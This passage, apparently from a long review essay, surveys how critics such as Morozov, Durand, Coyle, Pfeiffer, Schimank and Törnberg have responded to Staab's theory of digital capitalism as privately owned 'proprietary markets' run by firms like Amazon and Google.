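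A dispute about "techno-feudalism" tests the claim further. Techno-feudalism is the theory that the digital giants live off rent and dependence, as feudal lords did, and that capitalism is therefore turning into something else. Morozov and the French economist Cédric Durand, who wrote *Techno-féodalisme*, are debating that theory, not reviewing Staab, but much of what they say also applies to his rentiers.

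According to Morozov's summary of the book, Durand argues that capitalism was dynamic because competition forced companies to invest in cheaper and better production. Digital companies weaken that pressure by tying users and their data to their own platforms. They can then take a share of what other companies produce, and their investment serves what Durand calls "predation".

Morozov replies that rentiers wouldn't need to spend as much as Google and Amazon do. Google's parent company, Alphabet, increased its research and development spending from $16.6 billion in 2017 to $27.5 billion in 2020. Amazon spent $42.7 billion in 2020 and employed more than a million people. Morozov sees Google as a capitalist producer whose product is search results. He accepts that a rival search engine would be extremely expensive to build, but denies that this makes Google's income rent, because a big enough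 investor could pay for one.

These figures are evidence against the picture of an idle landlord, but they don't show that the companies face much competition. A monopolist might spend just as heavily to protect its position, as Schumpeter's theory implies. The figures are stronger evidence against Staab's argument that the income is rent because a market costs so little to run. Alphabet's research budget in 2020 was about two thirds of its $41 billion profit. Some of that budget went to projects unrelated to search or advertising, so one would need to know what each market costs to run to settle the matter.

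Durand answered in the same journal, New Left Review. He defines the techno-feudal tendency as a blockage in the whole world economy. Capital can no longer earn returns by producing basic mass goods and depends on political help, such as guaranteed monopolies and support for financial speculation. He treats this as a hypothesis to investigate, and admits that if the productive side of the digital economy prevails, his critique will have been like Don Quixote's attack on the windmill.

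Staab agrees with Durand about stagnation, but Durand's emphasis on political help is hard to reconcile with Staab's view that the state loses from privatised mercantilism. Morozov disagrees with Durand about much else but also insists on the role of the state, and he criticises Durand's *Techno-féodalisme* for saying too little about American support for the technology industry. He points out that Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt led an advisory board to the Pentagon, and that Mark Zuckerberg has argued against breaking up Facebook by saying it would help China. Morozov allows that the companies may have weakened European and Latin American states, so Staab's view that the state loses looks more convincing for Europe than for the United States.

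*Technofeudalism Is Just Capitalism*, a 2025 essay in the socialist journal Catalyst, criticizes both Durand and the economist Yanis Varoufakis, who argues that "cloud rent" has replaced profit and ended capitalism. According to the essay, they claim that companies such as Amazon and Google charge rents to the businesses that sell apps on their platforms, and grew rich on the money that central banks created after the crisis of 2007–8. Both points are close to Staab's. But the essay objects to the conclusion that capitalism is over, which Staab doesn't draw, and his theory of rent doesn't depend on feudalism having returned.

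## What have reviewers and scholars made of it?

The English edition seems to have received few reviews. Two from 2024 are easy to find: Diane Coyle's in the *Financial Times* and a notice by Y. R. Magrass in CHOICE, a magazine that helps academic libraries decide what to buy. Others may exist, since specialist journals often take years to review a book.

Magrass, of the University of Massachusetts Dartmouth, recommends the book to advanced undergraduates, academics and professionals, and writes that it "should raise alarm for many readers". The publisher reprints only that sentence and the recommendation, so it's unclear from the excerpts what Magrass found alarming. Coyle, an economist and professor of public policy at Cambridge, discusses the book's argument.

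### Company towns

Staab compares the internet giants to the East India Company. Coyle was reminded of company towns, which employers built for their workers. Some employers, such as the manufacturers who built Port Sunlight and Bournville, cared about their workers, if in an overbearing way. Others paid low wages in their own money, which workers could spend only at the company's expensive shops.

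She thinks the giants resemble both, because they combine services people value with control over the people who use them. Billions of people value the search engines, maps and email they get from Google or Apple, often for free, and she thinks critics who ignore this lose credibility. Staab admits it, which is one reason she calls his book nuanced and "not just another anti-capitalist rant".

The company-town comparison works well for users, who get real amenities from a company that makes it hard to leave, but less well for Amazon's independent traders. A company town's owner paid its residents, whereas Amazon charges its traders, so the trade monopoly is a better precedent for them.

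Coyle agrees with Staab that the companies are markets in which producers operate, and she applies this to competition policy. Under the older approach, regulators would have let Amazon buy iRobot, which makes Roomba robot vacuum cleaners, because they would have seen no connection between those and online retail. By the time of her review, Amazon had dropped its bid because the European and American authorities seemed likely to block it. Coyle explains that regulators now see how such purchases helped the companies build their power. The American government had also just sued Apple, and she says the case centers on locking in consumers and locking out other providers.

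She also points out a side effect she thinks few people have noticed. According to Staab, a start-up can grow only by selling itself to one of the giants. If regulators block these sales, they may also remove the quick profit that attracts founders and investors. iRobot is an imperfect example because it was a long-established company by then, but the point follows from Staab's theory. A start-up that can't sell itself still needs the giants' markets to reach customers, so blocking acquisitions would help it much more if regulators also limited what the owners of those markets can charge.

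### Was demand saturated by the 1970s?

Coyle objects mainly to Staab's idea of superabundance. She takes him to believe that people already owned all they needed by the 1970s, which doesn't match her own memories of those years. She thinks macroeconomic events explain the weak sales of the early 1970s more easily than the old age of an economic system does. She doesn't name the events, but the 1973 oil shock and the recession that followed are the obvious candidates.

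One person's memory is weak evidence, and Staab's claim is easier to defend if it concerns particular goods and not everything people might want. For example, in a country of ten million households where a washing machine lasts ten years, manufacturers would sell a million a year if households bought their first machines at an even rate over a decade. After that, every household would have one, and manufacturers would still sell a million a year as replacements. Saturation would have stopped sales from growing but wouldn't have made them fall. Coyle and Staab could therefore both be right, because saturation could help to explain decades of slow growth, while a sudden drop in sales needs another cause, such as a recession.

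The claim that the whole economy is saturated is much harder to defend. People who own a washing machine can spend their money on holidays, computers or a bigger flat, and people in rich countries consume far more today than they did in 1970. Staab would have to show that demand for new products no longer makes up for weak demand for old ones. Slow growth alone isn't enough evidence, because economists have other explanations for it.

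### The theory without superabundance

Voß quotes a passage from the German edition in which Staab insists that digital capitalism has to be understood through a logic of non-scarcity rather than the problem of scarcity.

Still, his account of how a market owner makes money holds even if demand isn't saturated. The invented seller from earlier could sell 1,000 units on the platform or 100 outside it, and would leave only if commission rose above 18 per cent. If demand doubles, to 2,000 units on the platform and 200 outside, the limit is still 18 per cent, because it depends on the ratio between the two. The most the owner can take rises from £18,000 to £36,000. The owner would lose out if the seller had a better alternative.

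The damage to the historical part of the theory is greater. Staab uses saturated demand to explain why companies turned from selling goods to owning markets, and to justify comparing the present to the age of mercantilism. Without it, he would still have a good description of Amazon and Apple but would need another explanation of why such companies became so important when they did. Surplus capital, network effects and cheap copying could provide much of that explanation.

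Coyle's objection does not address the supply side of superabundance, the near-zero cost of copying digital goods. In *"Digitaler Kapitalismus" – der Generalschlüssel für die Kernprobleme heutiger Gesellschaften?*, an article on the German edition, the sociologist Uwe Schimank (2022) questions it. He accepts that copying a file costs almost nothing, but points out that Gutenberg's printing press was already an enormous step in the same direction. Closing off a market to create artificial scarcity is also an old solution. This makes Staab's theory less novel but not wrong, and the difference in cost still matters because a printer has to pay for paper.

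### The difficulty of selling

Sabine Pfeiffer explains the same companies without relying on satisfied customers. Pfeiffer (2022), in *Digital Capitalism and Distributive Forces*, starts from Marx's distinction between producing value and realising it by selling the product. She argues that companies have become so good at production that their main problem is now selling. They compete for too few buyers and use digital technology mostly to reach them faster and more reliably.

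She calls the means of doing this distributive forces and divides them into advertising and marketing, transport and warehousing, and control and prediction. She reasons that because Facebook and Google make enormous sums from advertising, other companies must be desperate enough for sales to pay them.

Chris Till (2024), reviewing her book in *Contemporary Sociology*, picks out container shipping as a key example. Moving a single item across the world is very cheap, but sending a ship is expensive and is profitable only if the ship is full. Manufacturers therefore make enough goods to fill it, whether or not anyone has asked for them, and somebody then has to create the demand. Expensive production lines have the same effect because they are profitable only at full capacity.

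Pfeiffer's account gives Staab a possible reply to Coyle. In it, there are more goods than people can afford at their present incomes, though people may still want much more than they have. Her example is carmakers, which advertise harder, offer leasing deals or buy their own cars for car-sharing start-ups rather than simply cutting prices until everything is sold. A shortage of buyers is therefore compatible with what Coyle remembers about the 1970s, when plenty of people wanted things they couldn't pay for.

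Pfeiffer's explanation also has a weakness. She regards overproduction as a normal result of capitalism, so overproduction alone can't explain why Amazon became so powerful in the 2000s rather than some mail-order company in the 1960s. She argues that the problem has got worse and that digital technology is particularly well suited to dealing with it. She also thinks this solution defeats itself. If two competitors pay Facebook for the same targeted adverts, neither is likely to sell many more of its surplus goods.

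Like Staab and Nachtwey, she uses Amazon as her model case, but she is more interested in its parcels than its e-books. Till reports that she sees digital goods as neither specific to digital capitalism nor characteristic of it. She also denies that Amazon is merely a delivery system that adds no value. A manufacturer that gets its money back sooner can start the next round of production sooner, and some goods lose value while they are unsold.

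Pfeiffer differs most from Staab here, because he regards the commission as rent, while in her theory at least part of it pays for something useful. The invented seller could make 900 more sales on the platform than elsewhere. If those buyers would otherwise have bought nothing, or would have taken much longer to find, the owner has helped to solve the seller's problem. If the platform drew them away from other shops, the owner is charging for access to customers the seller could once have reached without it. Both are probably true of Amazon, in proportions that neither theory can predict.

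Pfeiffer's book makes one of the most direct challenges to Staab's theory, but English readers could easily miss that she had him in mind. The German original discusses him at length as one of three theorists of digital capitalism. It objects that he adopts the textbook economist's view of scarcity, when industrial companies have always produced too much, from steel to food. The English edition drops him from the discussion and the bibliography, possibly because his book had not yet come out in English, and directs some of the criticism at Michael Betancourt, another of the three.

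### Brokers with powerful clients

Schimank doubts that the internet companies are as new as Staab thinks. He writes that a business that makes money by bringing buyers and sellers together is a broker, and that people have long used brokers to find a flat or a spouse. Brokers usually have competitors, but he accepts that some of these companies no longer have many and can then control information, access, prices and performance much as Staab describes.

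He doesn't expect consumers to rebel, because they pay little or nothing, would struggle without the platform, and doubt that anyone would join them. Small producers also have to tolerate a lot because they need to be visible. But he asks whether a platform could really blackmail Boeing, Walmart, Bayer, Volkswagen or the bank BNP Paribas. He expects large companies to resist once the charges become too high, and to keep their own sales channels in the meantime.

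This is a good objection to the idea that market owners will dictate terms to the whole economy. Airlines, for example, don't buy planes through an app store. The objection is weaker if, as Staab argues, paying for a prominent place in Google's results counts as paying to enter a market, because even a very large company may find it hard to do without that place. Dependence on platforms also varies within an industry. An airline can negotiate directly with Boeing and still need Google to fill its seats.

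Schimank thinks Staab gives too little attention to a second source of income, the data that transactions leave behind. The companies first used these data to improve their own offers, then found that producers would pay for the data, and later that others would too. He suspects that on some platforms the data now earn more than the brokerage. If so, Zuboff's or Srnicek's theory would describe a larger part of those companies' business than Staab's.

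Schimank mainly doubts that the changes Staab describes amount to a new era. He cites the sociologist Ulrich Dolata's finding that platforms account for only a few per cent of employment and of value added. Schimank grants that platforms can be a bottleneck for much of the economy, but denies that this makes them the sector that directs the rest. He complains that sociologists keep announcing historic changes that everyone soon forgets. Staab described his theory as a scenario, which partly answers this complaint, but using "digital capitalism" in the book's title invites it.

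Schimank is just as sceptical about the effect on society. Pop music, for example, has helped teenagers work out who they are since the 1950s, and record companies and streaming services have both wanted to profit from it. He asks what exactly has changed, and recalls that record companies in the 1960s interfered with musicians at least as much. He argues that researchers need evidence before they say that platforms have reshaped private life, though he doesn't claim that nothing has changed.

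### Proprietary markets in English

The phrase "proprietary market" also appears in English-language work other than Staab's book. Petter Törnberg's *How platforms govern* (2023) makes "digital proprietary markets" central to its account of how platform companies regulate social life. Like Staab, Törnberg uses regulation theory and treats these markets as the outcome of trends already under way, such as financialisation and privatisation. He argues that platforms depend on monopolising regulation and therefore compete directly with states.

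Törnberg's *Platforms as States*, a chapter for *Data Power in Action*, divides the history into three stages. Under Fordism, markets and their regulation were national. Under post-Fordism, markets crossed borders, but states still regulated them. In digital capitalism, private companies that operate across borders both own and regulate the markets. Staab also describes three stages, but he distinguishes them by whether producers, consumers or merchants have the most power.

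Like Staab, Törnberg also presents the platform as capitalism's answer to goods that cost almost nothing to copy, because its owner can create scarcity by controlling access. He calls the largest platform companies "company-states", which is close to Staab's comparison with the chartered trading companies. But when he explains the proprietary market in this chapter, he credits a 2017 article by Paul Langley and Andrew Leyshon, published two years before Staab's German book. He cites Sarah Barns for the idea that the market has ended up annexing the market itself. The two theories may have grown out of the same earlier work, so the spread of the phrase is poor evidence of Staab's influence.

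Törnberg and Staab also apply the term "proprietary markets" to different companies. Törnberg's first examples are Airbnb and Uber. Staab reserves the term for the few companies, such as Apple and Google, that own the app stores Uber and others need to reach their customers. Far more markets therefore count as proprietary under Törnberg's usage than under Staab's.

Törnberg helps with one difficulty in Staab's theory. He observes that Amazon is "not even close to having a monopoly on retail" but argues that it can still collect monopoly rents through lock-in, network effects and the data it gathers. This is a better defence of the theory than pointing to Amazon's size, but it leaves open why sellers with good alternatives would pay those rents.

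*Commodification and Disruption*, the Weizenbaum Journal article discussed earlier, clearly cites Staab in English, but it cites the German edition, so it can't show what difference the translation has made. It cites him, along with Törnberg and Vili Lehdonvirta, for the point that platforms design markets as well as operate in them. But it also classifies platforms as a form of organisation distinct from markets, hierarchies and networks, because they "co-opt" what their users do. Amazon, for instance, gets its product reviews from customers for free. On this view, Amazon organises a market but isn't one itself. This is less memorable than Staab's formula but probably more accurate, since much of what he describes, from setting the rules to excluding sellers, is done by a company, not a market.
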